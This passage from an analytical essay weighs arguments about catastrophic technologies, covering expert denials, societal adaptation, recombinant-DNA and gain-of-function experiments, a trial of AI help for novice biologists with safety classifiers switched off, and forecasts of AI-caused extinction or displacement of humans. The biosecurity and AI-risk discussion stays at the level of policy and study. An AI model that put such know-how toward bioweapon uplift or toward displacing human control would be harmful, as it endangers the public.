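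Grey goo is also only one way the technology could do harm. Open Philanthropy was highly uncertain whether anyone could make such replicators, and noted that someone would have to design them deliberately. It thought molecular manufacturing would probably make weapons much easier to develop, and quick and cheap to mass-produce. One participant in the mailing-list discussion *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* argued similarly that even if every detail of the paper were true, nations with the technology might destroy each other with mass-produced aircraft and nuclear weapons long before anyone built a replicator.

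### How experts come to be wrong

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had a good reason to think so, because physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them, and so few protons hit a nucleus that the experiments used far more energy than they released. But this was an obstacle to only one method. Leo Szilard read Rutherford's remark and thought of another that used neutrons, which nuclei do not repel. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would produce the neutrons it needed to continue. A team in Chicago achieved a chain reaction nine years later.

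Admiral Leahy made a different mistake when he called the atomic bomb project "the biggest fool thing we have ever done". People often quote him as an example of ignorance or a lack of imagination, but Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, disagrees. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and knew the navy's weapons well. However, his expertise was in explosives that release chemical energy, which the bomb didn't use. The bomb brought together two lumps of inert material, each small enough for one person to carry, and nothing in the science of ordinary explosives suggests that this could destroy a city. The physicists who understood how the bomb worked expected it to go off.

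Many denials of this kind have been right, but people have less reason to remember them. Inventors have proposed perpetual-motion machines for centuries, and scientists have dismissed the designs, often without examining them. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Physicists objected that fusion on the scale they claimed should have given off enough neutrons to kill the chemists, and other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result.

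An expert who says there is no known way to build something is describing the present state of engineering, which changes. An expert who can name an obstacle has better evidence, but only against the designs it affects. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual-motion machines of any design. Other obstacles are narrower. The inefficiency of protons ruled out only one way of getting energy from atoms, and the "fat fingers" problem ruled out only one kind of assembler.

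Existing examples can also show that an obstacle doesn't apply in every case. Ribosomes assemble proteins out of smaller molecules in every living cell, so at least some molecular machines are possible. Nielsen adds that something like grey goo has happened at least twice, when life began and when microbes filled the air with oxygen. These cases make it harder to dismiss the idea that replicators could transform the planet, but they took far longer than the few days in Drexler's scenario, so they are poor evidence about a fast catastrophe.

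### Society would adapt

The other common argument for no is that society would contain the harm even if somebody built a dangerous technology. Nielsen calls this the best sceptical response, though he disagrees with it. On this view, new technologies usually start out weak, rare and expensive, so their early harms are small and serve as warnings. Institutions respond, and the knowledge that made the danger possible also improves the defences. Nielsen grants that for each problem as stubborn as asbestos or leaded petrol, existing institutions have largely overcome the early problems of thousands of other innovations.

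The ozone treaty is a good example of containing a harmful technology. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases. Fire is harder to contain because anyone can start one, but people made it manageable with safer buildings and cities.

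Companies also do a lot to make products safer without a treaty. After several Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in the 1950s, the manufacturer strengthened the cabins. Nielsen notes that airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. He thinks markets work well when customers are the ones harmed and see the harm quickly, but badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with cigarettes, or affects other people, as with air pollution. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought the product.

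The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this kind of argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades. Turning a new method into products takes longer than inventing it, and getting organisations to change how they work takes longer still. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads at a similar pace, institutions will have time to respond.

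Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the best place to stop misuse is inside the AI system. A system that writes an email can't detect whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so the main defences have to be elsewhere, such as in email filters and web browsers. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They are wary of restricting powerful AI to a few organisations. Defenders can also use AI, for instance to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

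### Speed, attack and second chances

One reply is that the danger may grow faster than the defences. Nielsen points out that defending against a new threat often requires the whole of society to coordinate, and institutions move more slowly than technology. The ozone treaty took 13 years from the first warning, which was fast for diplomacy but would be far too slow for a pandemic. Nielsen has considerable faith in human ingenuity if discoveries continue at their present pace, but he fears that superintelligent AI would speed them up ten or a hundred times.

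Narayanan and Kapoor's answer, that new methods spread slowly, is convincing for hospitals and banks but less so for terrorists, who don't have to wait for a regulator's approval or retrain a workforce. One group that adopts a technology early may be enough to cause a catastrophe, however slowly everyone else adopts it. That group would still have to buy materials, make them work and avoid the police, so slow adoption offers some protection.

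Attack may also be easier than defence. An attacker has to succeed only once, in one place, while defenders may have to protect everyone all the time. In an invented example, a group spends $100,000 making a contagious virus, which then spreads at no further cost to them. Vaccinating eight billion people at $1 each would cost $8 billion, 80,000 times as much.

Defence may still be affordable at that ratio, because defenders are usually far richer and more numerous than attackers. The United States can afford to protect itself against fire even though a match costs almost nothing, and $8 billion is less than 3 per cent of what it spends on that protection each year. Success depends on whether the vaccine exists, works and reaches people in time. Nielsen passes on a half-joking observation that high-security laboratory space costs within a small multiple of the price of San Francisco property,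 very roughly $1,000 a square foot. He suggests that people might find it worthwhile to secure all their buildings if biological disasters became common enough. Rich cities could perhaps afford this, but at that price 500 square feet for everyone alive would cost more than 30 times the world's annual output. Improving existing buildings would be cheaper.

The most serious reply is that some harms allow no second try. Engineers made airliners safe by studying crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people and left everyone else able to learn from it. Drexler wrote that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents" with replicating assemblers, because the first might leave nobody to learn from it. For the same reason, the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is less reassuring than it looks. By Nielsen's account, on at least two occasions one man's decision prevented a full-scale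 nuclear exchange.

An advocate of adaptation can answer that smaller disasters of the same kind would come before most catastrophes. Weak engineered germs would probably appear before very deadly ones, and a small outbreak might frighten governments into action. This argument is plausible for harms that can occur at many scales, but less so for mirror bacteria, because a single release that took hold in soil and water might be impossible to reverse.

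### When the container is the danger

People who expect governments to contain a dangerous technology may also be trusting the wrong institution. Bostrom argues that civilisation would need real-time worldwide surveillance to have a general ability to deal with "easy nukes" and similar inventions. He sees this as a considerable reason for such surveillance, to be weighed against its dangers, including totalitarian rule.

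Economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied in 2022 that states strong enough to do this are themselves a source of catastrophe. States built the arsenals that could now destroy civilisation. A government that watched everyone could stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics, and might even create them to keep its position. Governments also don't reliably act on what they know. Economists have long explained that farm subsidies are wasteful, but nearly every country has them because they benefit a small and politically active group.

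Tabarrok prefers faster progress, which might produce an antidote (vaccines, protective equipment or better immune systems) to each dangerous invention. Critics answered that an antidote has to be deployed as well as discovered. Someone could release a virus the day after inventing it, while a vaccine discovered on the same day would still have to reach billions of people. Tabarrok replied that something counts as an antidote only if it is powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger when both appear together. Antidotes then work by definition, but we have no assurance that one will appear for each danger.

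His argument is a good reason not to assume that a powerful state would keep everyone safe. If he is right, one of the ways society might contain dangerous inventions is less reliable than it seems. But he doesn't show that technology can't cause a catastrophe, since he grants for the sake of argument that some inventions would be that dangerous.

### Tests for each kind of no

One way to test a claim that a technology can't be built is to ask what would stop a well-funded team from building it. If the answer is only that nobody knows how, the claim may hold for this year's technology but is little guide to the technology of 2050. If the answer is an obstacle, the next questions are whether it affects every design or just the one the sceptic has in mind, whether anything in nature already gets round it, and whether the sceptic's expertise covers the mechanism. If the obstacle depends on a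 number, such as an error rate, somebody may be able to measure it. Smalley's objection about fingers doesn't apply to every design, while Moriarty's obstacles do and come with a rough date.

When someone says that society would contain the harm, compare the time it would take to spread with the time the defence would take to work, and ask what happens if the defence fails once:

| Danger | Smaller harms first? | Time to respond | Could society recover from the first failure? |
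|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in airliners | Yes, single crashes | Months or years | Yes |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Yes, gradual thinning | Decades | Yes |
| Engineered pandemic | Probably, if weaker germs come first | Weeks or months | Depends on how deadly it is |
| Grey goo, in Freitas's slow case | Perhaps, a local outbreak | About 20 months | Only with a defence ready |
| Mirror bacteria | Perhaps not | Unknown | Perhaps not |

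The defence also has to be specific. People can check a claim like "We would develop a vaccine" once its author says how many months that would take, who would pay for the doses, and how many people the disease would kill in the meantime.

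## What experiments can settle

Experiments could answer some of the questions these arguments leave open. Since nobody can cause a catastrophe to find out whether it is possible, experimenters test a single step in the sequence of events that would lead to one. When physicists at Oak Ridge measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, for example, they learnt something about the danger of igniting the atmosphere.

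How much a result matters depends on how likely the link seemed beforehand. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 5 per cent chance because they think one link has a 50 per cent chance of holding and all the others together have a 10 per cent chance. If an experiment shows that the link holds, their estimate rises to 10 per cent. If it shows that the link fails, their estimate for that path drops to zero. Someone who was already 95 per cent sure of the link would learn very little from seeing it hold, but would change their mind completely if it failed.

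A null result, in which experimenters find no effect, is harder to interpret. There may be no effect, or the experiment may have been too small or too crude to detect one. A null result is good evidence only if the experiment would probably have found an effect large enough to matter.

### Recombinant DNA

In June 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that the altered bacteria might give people cancer (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*). He and a colleague drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it.

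Berg and other leading biologists published a letter in 1974 asking researchers to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins sequences from different sources. *Trust in Science* quotes their fear of new infectious DNA "whose biological properties cannot be completely predicted in advance". In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume if the safeguards matched the estimated risk. They knew that the estimates would rest on intuition until someone did the experiments.

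A team at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) later did some of these experiments with polyoma, a virus that infects mice. To test whether bacteria carrying a virus's DNA could infect an animal, the team gave mice bacteria that carried polyoma DNA and generally found no infection. In a related study of the DNA alone, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective than the virus at starting an infection. Mice that ate the DNA did not become infected, even at doses at least a thousand times the amount needed to infect a mouse by injection. This null result is convincing because the infections in the injected mice showed that the test could detect infection.

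In the same study, intact viral DNA caused tumours in about 10 per cent of the newborn hamsters that received it. DNA cut at a particular point caused tumours in 50 per cent, even though cutting made it less infectious to mice. So finding no infection couldn't rule out a risk of cancer.

The polyoma experiments were probably only one of several reasons why NIH relaxed its rules. NIH had already revised its requirements for *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, in January 1979, according to the introduction to the *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary on the exemption of E. coli* (Fredrickson was NIH's director). Israel and colleagues published their paper that March, though officials may have known the results earlier. Officials also knew that K-12 survives poorly in the human gut, and that several years of experiments in many laboratories had caused no known epidemic. NIH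 later exempted most work with the strain, and its *Appendix C. Exemptions Under Section III-F-6* lists this work among the experiments that do not pose a significant risk.

People often tell this as a success story in which scientists paused, checked and carried on safely. Cobb's report on the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), begins by telling insulin users to be grateful for genetic engineering and Asilomar, since engineered microbes now make insulin. Other retrospectives are less admiring. *Taking responsibility* calls the meeting "near-mythic" and argues that the model of scientists governing themselves has bred distrust. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that the participants were mostly excited about doing the work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes a Yale scientist who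 argued at an earlier Asilomar meeting that people trying to control cancer ought "to accept some risk".

The critics are right that the people who decided when the work was safe enough were mostly people who wanted to do it, but those people could still have been right about the danger. The absence of disasters since 1975 can't settle whether they were, since the safeguards may have prevented them. The polyoma experiments are better evidence because they tested part of the danger directly, but they tested only one kind of accident. No experiment on mice could show whether it was ethical to move genes between species or whether this would lead to the genetic engineering of humans, which *A Controversy On Tape* reports people were also asking.

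### AI and novices in the laboratory

A more recent experiment tested one step in the argument that AI will help people make biological weapons. By early 2025, AI models were beating most virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, but it was unclear whether they could help an untrained person do the work by hand.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the best AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were switched off. The staff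 who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did. With so few successes, luck matters a great deal, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it, and the data would be compatible with either.

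The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than its designers expected. They had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would succeed. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise in the success rate from about 7 to 12 per cent.

Suppose someone thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds and that it made no difference. The trial would give a null result about 64 per cent of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95 per cent of the time if it made no difference. After learning only that the result was null, this person should still give the doubling a 40 per cent chance (64 divided by 64 plus 95). If the trial had had a 90 per cent chance of detecting the doubling, a null result would have lowered that figure to about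 10 per cent.

Hong and colleagues later combined the results for all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This supports neither "no uplift" nor "large uplift". The best estimate is an improvement, with an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at least a little, but the interval includes no effect and makes a fivefold improvement very unlikely. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance, though other models gave similar answers.

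By a rough calculation, a trial with about 450 people in each group, six times as many as took part in this one, would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Researchers could also measure a step that more people complete. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, and 68.8 per cent of it grew cells, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. But success at an easier step is weaker evidence that a novice could finish the whole job.

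Hong and colleagues had expected fewer people in the internet group to succeed at growing cells without a teacher, because the task was thought to require tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. The trial partly supports their argument, but more than 90 per cent of both groups failed to complete the core tasks.

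Newer models could also change the result. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and their laboratory notebooks, and found that the models often gave bad advice about a planning step done entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials for one task, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly, but only 29 had used a plan that could work. Twelve succeeded, which is 21 per cent of 56 but 41 per cent of 29, so bad advice may explain many failures that looked like clumsiness.

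Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes. This is a good reason to expect more uplift, but they tested the models' advice rather than what novices could do with it. The 29 people with a workable plan may also have been better than the others at laboratory work. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

Even a perfect trial would differ from the situation people fear. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and all the materials, which made the task easier than it would be for a terrorist. But participants couldn't ask an expert for help or study at home, which made it harder. One of the trial's leaders wrote for METR (2026), which measures what AI can do, that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. He suggests repeating them about twice a year, because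 four new leading models came out while this trial was running. It cost $1.9 million, so expense is not the main obstacle to repeating it.

It also helps to ask before an experiment how its result would change estimates of risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. It makes sense for risk to rise much less than skill if laboratory skill is only one of several things an attacker needs.

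### When the experiment adds risk

Sometimes the only direct way to test a link is to make the dangerous thing. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it could not spread from person to person. *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes how two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands, investigated whether it could evolve to do so. Both produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people.

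The result was strong evidence that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, though not proof that it would spread between humans. The experiments also created such viruses in two laboratories, from which they might escape. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) reports that 22 virologists then announced their interest in similar work on another bird flu, H7N9.

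Whether such work is worth the risk depends partly on how often accidents happen, and two estimates described in *Gain-of-Function Research* differ by a factor of at least three million. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate that each laboratory doing this work would have a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance per year of starting a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch experiments, started from the same data but allowed for his laboratory's special precautions, and concluded that the laboratory would cause a pandemic once every 33 billion years.

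Fouchier was right that a laboratory's precautions matter, but his figure leaves out the chance that his argument is flawed, a problem Ord and colleagues identified in reports on colliders. If that chance is one in a thousand, and the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures is correct when his argument fails, the risk is about one pandemic in ten million years, over 3,000 times his estimate.

The consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* multiplies this by eight to allow for deliberate misuse and for research in other countries. Lipsitch and Inglesby give similar figures for a single laboratory, so on their estimate ten laboratories would have about ten times the risk.

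Past laboratory accidents offer only limited reassurance. American laboratories reported 639 possible releases of dangerous germs and toxins from 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infections, and none of the infected people died or infected anyone else. But even if each infection had a 20 per cent chance of spreading, there would be about a 9 per cent chance of no spread in 11 cases. A virus deliberately adapted to spread through the air might also be far more contagious than the germs in that record.

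The case for such an experiment is strongest when the answer would change what people do and no safer experiment could supply it. Virologists who already expected that H5N1 could spread between mammals learnt little from the ferret experiments that would justify even a small chance of a pandemic. Those who had doubted it learnt more, but they still had to show that vaccines or surveillance would improve as a result. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* proposes special scrutiny only for research on germs that would probably spread well between people, cause serious disease, meet no existing immunity and differ genetically from those in circulation, which excludes most biological research.

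## Weighing track records and expert opinion

Most people who have to judge a dangerous technology can't run an experiment on it, so they rely on what has happened before or on what experts think. Those who appeal to the past usually point out that none of humanity's many inventions has ended civilisation. This is some evidence of safety, but how much depends on assumptions that people rarely state.

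### A hundred inventions and no catastrophe

Suppose someone lists 100 major inventions, from the plough to the transistor, and notes that none has caused a catastrophe. By a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The next invention therefore has a 1 in 102 chance of causing a catastrophe, or about 1 per cent. The chance that at least one of the next 100 does so is 100/201, or about 50 per cent.

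The rule assumes that, before looking at any evidence, we think every level of risk per invention from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on risks near 0 and near 100 per cent, and gives about 0.5 per cent for the next invention and 29 per cent for the next 100. Hardly anyone really holds either view, since both imply that the very first invention had an even chance of causing a catastrophe. A sceptic might instead start with even odds that no invention can ever cause one, and use the uniform prior only for the other half of the probability:

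| View before seeing the record | Risk from the next invention | Risk from the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 1% | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5% | 29% |
| Even odds that it is impossible, otherwise uniform | 0.01% | 0.5% |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the estimated risk from the next 100 inventions varies by a factor of 100, so the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

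For almost any prior, the record suggests that the average risk per invention was probably below 3 per cent. If each invention had carried a 3 per cent risk, there would have been only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 of them unharmed. But an average risk of 1 per cent would fit the record reasonably well, and would still make a catastrophe more likely than not over the next 100 inventions.

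A longer list helps less than you might expect. After 10,000 inventions without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule puts the risk from the next one at 0.01 per cent, but the chance of a catastrophe in the next 10,000 is again about 50 per cent. However long the list is, the rule gives roughly even odds of a catastrophe among the same number of future inventions.

These estimates wrongly treat all inventions as equal draws from Bostrom's urn. The zip fastener caused no catastrophe because it had no way to kill hundreds of millions of people. If we count only inventions that plausibly could, such as nuclear weapons and engineered germs, the list might have five entries, and Laplace's rule would put the risk from the next such invention at one in seven. That figure is no more trustworthy than the others, but it shows how much of the reassurance came from inventions that were never dangerous. Destructive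 power has also grown, so older inventions such as the plough are a poor guide to the risks of newer ones such as synthetic biology.

Some trials also aren't over. Nuclear weapons, for example, count as a success in the list, but they still exist and could cause a catastrophe next year. The list also doesn't account for near misses. If the world has had two nuclear crises that each had a one in three chance of ending in full-scale war, there was a 44 per cent chance that both would end without one, and the list would then look the same as it does now.

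### The anthropic shadow

The record may also show no catastrophe because a catastrophe would have left nobody to read it. This is the selection effect that weakened the cosmic-ray argument for colliders. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom applied it to the history of natural disasters in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). "Anthropic shadow" is their term for the part of the past in which we could not find certain disasters, because we wouldn't exist if they had happened.

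Suppose a certain kind of disaster has a 50 per cent chance of striking each of 100 Earth-like planets, and it strikes 50 of them. If intelligent observers evolve on every planet that escapes but on only a tenth of those struck, 55 planets will have observers, and only five of those, or 9 per cent, will have the disaster in their past. Observers who estimated the risk from inhabited planets alone would get 9 per cent instead of 50. If the disaster always prevented observers from evolving, they would find no trace of it on any inhabited planet and might conclude that it never happens.

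The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that this biases our estimates in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). A thought experiment by another philosopher, John Leslie, shows why someone might agree with him. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and he survives. He could never have observed his own death, but his survival is still evidence that the marksmen meant to miss, because he was much more likely to survive if they did.

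The same reasoning greatly affects what we can infer from the list of inventions. Imagine a safe world where no invention can cause extinction and a dangerous one where each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. People are certain to survive 100 inventions in the safe world but have only about a 1 in 170 chance in the dangerous one. If survival counts as evidence, someone who began by thinking the two worlds equally likely should now be almost sure they live in the safe one. If it doesn't count, because no one could have observed anything else, they should still think the two equally likely.

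I think Leslie's prisoner is the better comparison for recent technology. People alive in 1945 could ask whether they would survive nuclear weapons, and they had no guarantee that they would. The comparison is harder to apply to disasters that struck before humans existed.

The dispute hardly matters for most of the harms that people call catastrophic. The anthropic shadow hides extinctions, but if an invention had killed a tenth of humanity in 1960, billions of survivors would have known about it. The absence of such disasters is therefore evidence, though it is subject to all the problems with counting inventions.

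### Choosing the past cases

Anyone who uses a track record has to decide which past cases resemble the new one. These cases are called the reference class, and people can often choose between several classes that lead to very different answers.

The track record for mirror bacteria, whose molecules would all be reversed, depends on which organisms they are grouped with. None of the organisms that biologists have altered in laboratories since the 1970s has caused a known epidemic, so that record is excellent. The record is mixed for species that people have carried to places where they have few enemies. Most of these die out, but a fungus brought to North America killed several billion chestnut trees. Both records are accurate, but neither includes a mirror organism.

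Arguments about AI have the same problem. In a 2023 study summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. People worried about AI started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Humans, for example, helped wipe out large mammals on most continents.

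The comparison with species is weaker than it sounds. Humans caused nearly all the extinctions, so the extinctions are closer to one case than to hundreds. Some species, such as rats and crows, have done well alongside us. People also design AI systems, test them and decide how many to make, while mammoths had no such control over humans. But the comparison with past inventions has an equally serious flaw, because no earlier invention could make plans of its own. Anyone who calls AI "just another technology" is assuming that this difference doesn't matter.

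Averaging the two base rates still requires choosing how much weight to give each. Suppose one is 0.1 per cent and the other 20 per cent. Equal weights give about 10 per cent, almost all of it from the second figure. Giving that figure a weight of one in 20 instead yields about 1 per cent. It is more useful to ask why the past cases turned out as they did, and whether the same cause is present now. Engineered bacteria have been harmless partly because laboratory strains survive poorly in the wild, and biologists can ask whether a mirror strain would also survive poorly there.

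### False alarms

Sceptics can also cite a track record of predicted disasters that never happened. Nielsen observes that many people dismiss the danger from superintelligence because it reminds them of the population bomb or the Y2K bug. He mentions these examples only in passing, but they are worth checking because predictions can fail for very different reasons.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes anyone started. Famines killed many people in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted. Efforts to prevent famine don't excuse the error, because Ehrlich had said that no response would be enough. High-yield wheat was already spreading in India and Pakistan when the book came out.

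President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 unless efforts to prevent it succeeded. There were four at the time and are nine today. His forecast was conditional, and governments went on to agree a non-proliferation treaty, which Nielsen lists among the cases where people dealt with a danger as it arose. We can't be sure how many states would have built bombs without the treaty, but it would be unfair to call the warning a false alarm.

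Y2K is harder to classify. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that these programs would fail when 1999 turned into 2000. The fault was real, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Some countries, including Italy, prepared much less than the United States and also had few problems, which suggests that at least part of the spending was unnecessary. But the comparison is imperfect, because software companies sent the same corrections to customers everywhere.

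A long list of false alarms affects only the probability we should give a new alarm before examining it. If 19 out of 20 past alarms had been wrong, that probability would be about 5 per cent, which is high when the alarm is about the death of hundreds of millions of people. The list also leaves out disasters that nobody predicted, such as the fallout that hit Marshall Islanders after the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, when lithium-7 in the bomb unexpectedly made the explosion much larger.

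### The forecasting tournament

Experts can in principle weigh all these considerations, so it makes sense to ask them for a probability. The most thorough attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the 169 participants were specialists in nuclear, biological, AI and other risks, and "superforecasters" (people who have done unusually well at predicting events up to about two years ahead). They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other, with prizes for good arguments.

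The definitions were precise. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, which today would be about 800 million people. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
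| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The figures for AI, which Rose Hadshar published with the Institute, come from only about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, almost twice the chance they gave AI, but thought them a fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction. In a separate survey, they gave engineered pathogens a 0.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and natural ones 1 per cent.

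The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk from individual causes add up to less than half of their estimate of the total risk. Medians from different questions needn't add up to the median for the total, and some forecasters may have been thinking of dangers they weren't asked about. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat such figures as precise.

A survey of the public that accompanied the tournament gives a stronger reason for caution. A reader of the announcement noticed that when people gave odds, such as "one in a million", instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An employee of the Institute replied that the tournament's participants were probably less affected, because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller could be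 as large as the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42 per cent of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Experts who agree to spend months debating extinction risk may also differ from colleagues who decline.

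### Paying people to be right about 2100

Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say about the distant future. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. For example, the five AI experts who scored highest put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the AI experts as a group.

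This is weaker evidence for the low estimates than it seems. Superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting others in their group, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The method also can't reveal an error that everyone shares, since people score well by correctly predicting that error.

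The outcome won't settle which group was right either. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* asks who would have been right if AI hasn't killed us by 2100. Suppose you now think the experts' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent are equally likely to be the correct risk. If humanity survives, your confidence in the superforecasters' figure would rise from 50 per cent to just under 51.

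A single number also doesn't show what kind of uncertainty a forecaster has. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die that you know has a star on one side and might have one on three others. If someone asks how confident you are of rolling a star, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one. If they ask whether a star could come up, 4/6 is reasonable, because as many as four sides could have one. Similarly, an expert who says "3 per cent" may know a lot about the risk and think it is small, or may know very little about how large it is.

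### Why they didn't agree

After four months of discussion, hardly any participants had changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to explain if participants were weighing evidence methodically. They think it makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

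Participants gave more mundane explanations. They exchanged written comments with teammates they knew only by username, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details.

The Institute's follow-up in April and May 2023 removed some of these obstacles. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the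 public had started to take notice of AI, not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Much of their apparent disagreement was about how quickly change would come. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being, were fairly close, at 40 and 30 per cent respectively.

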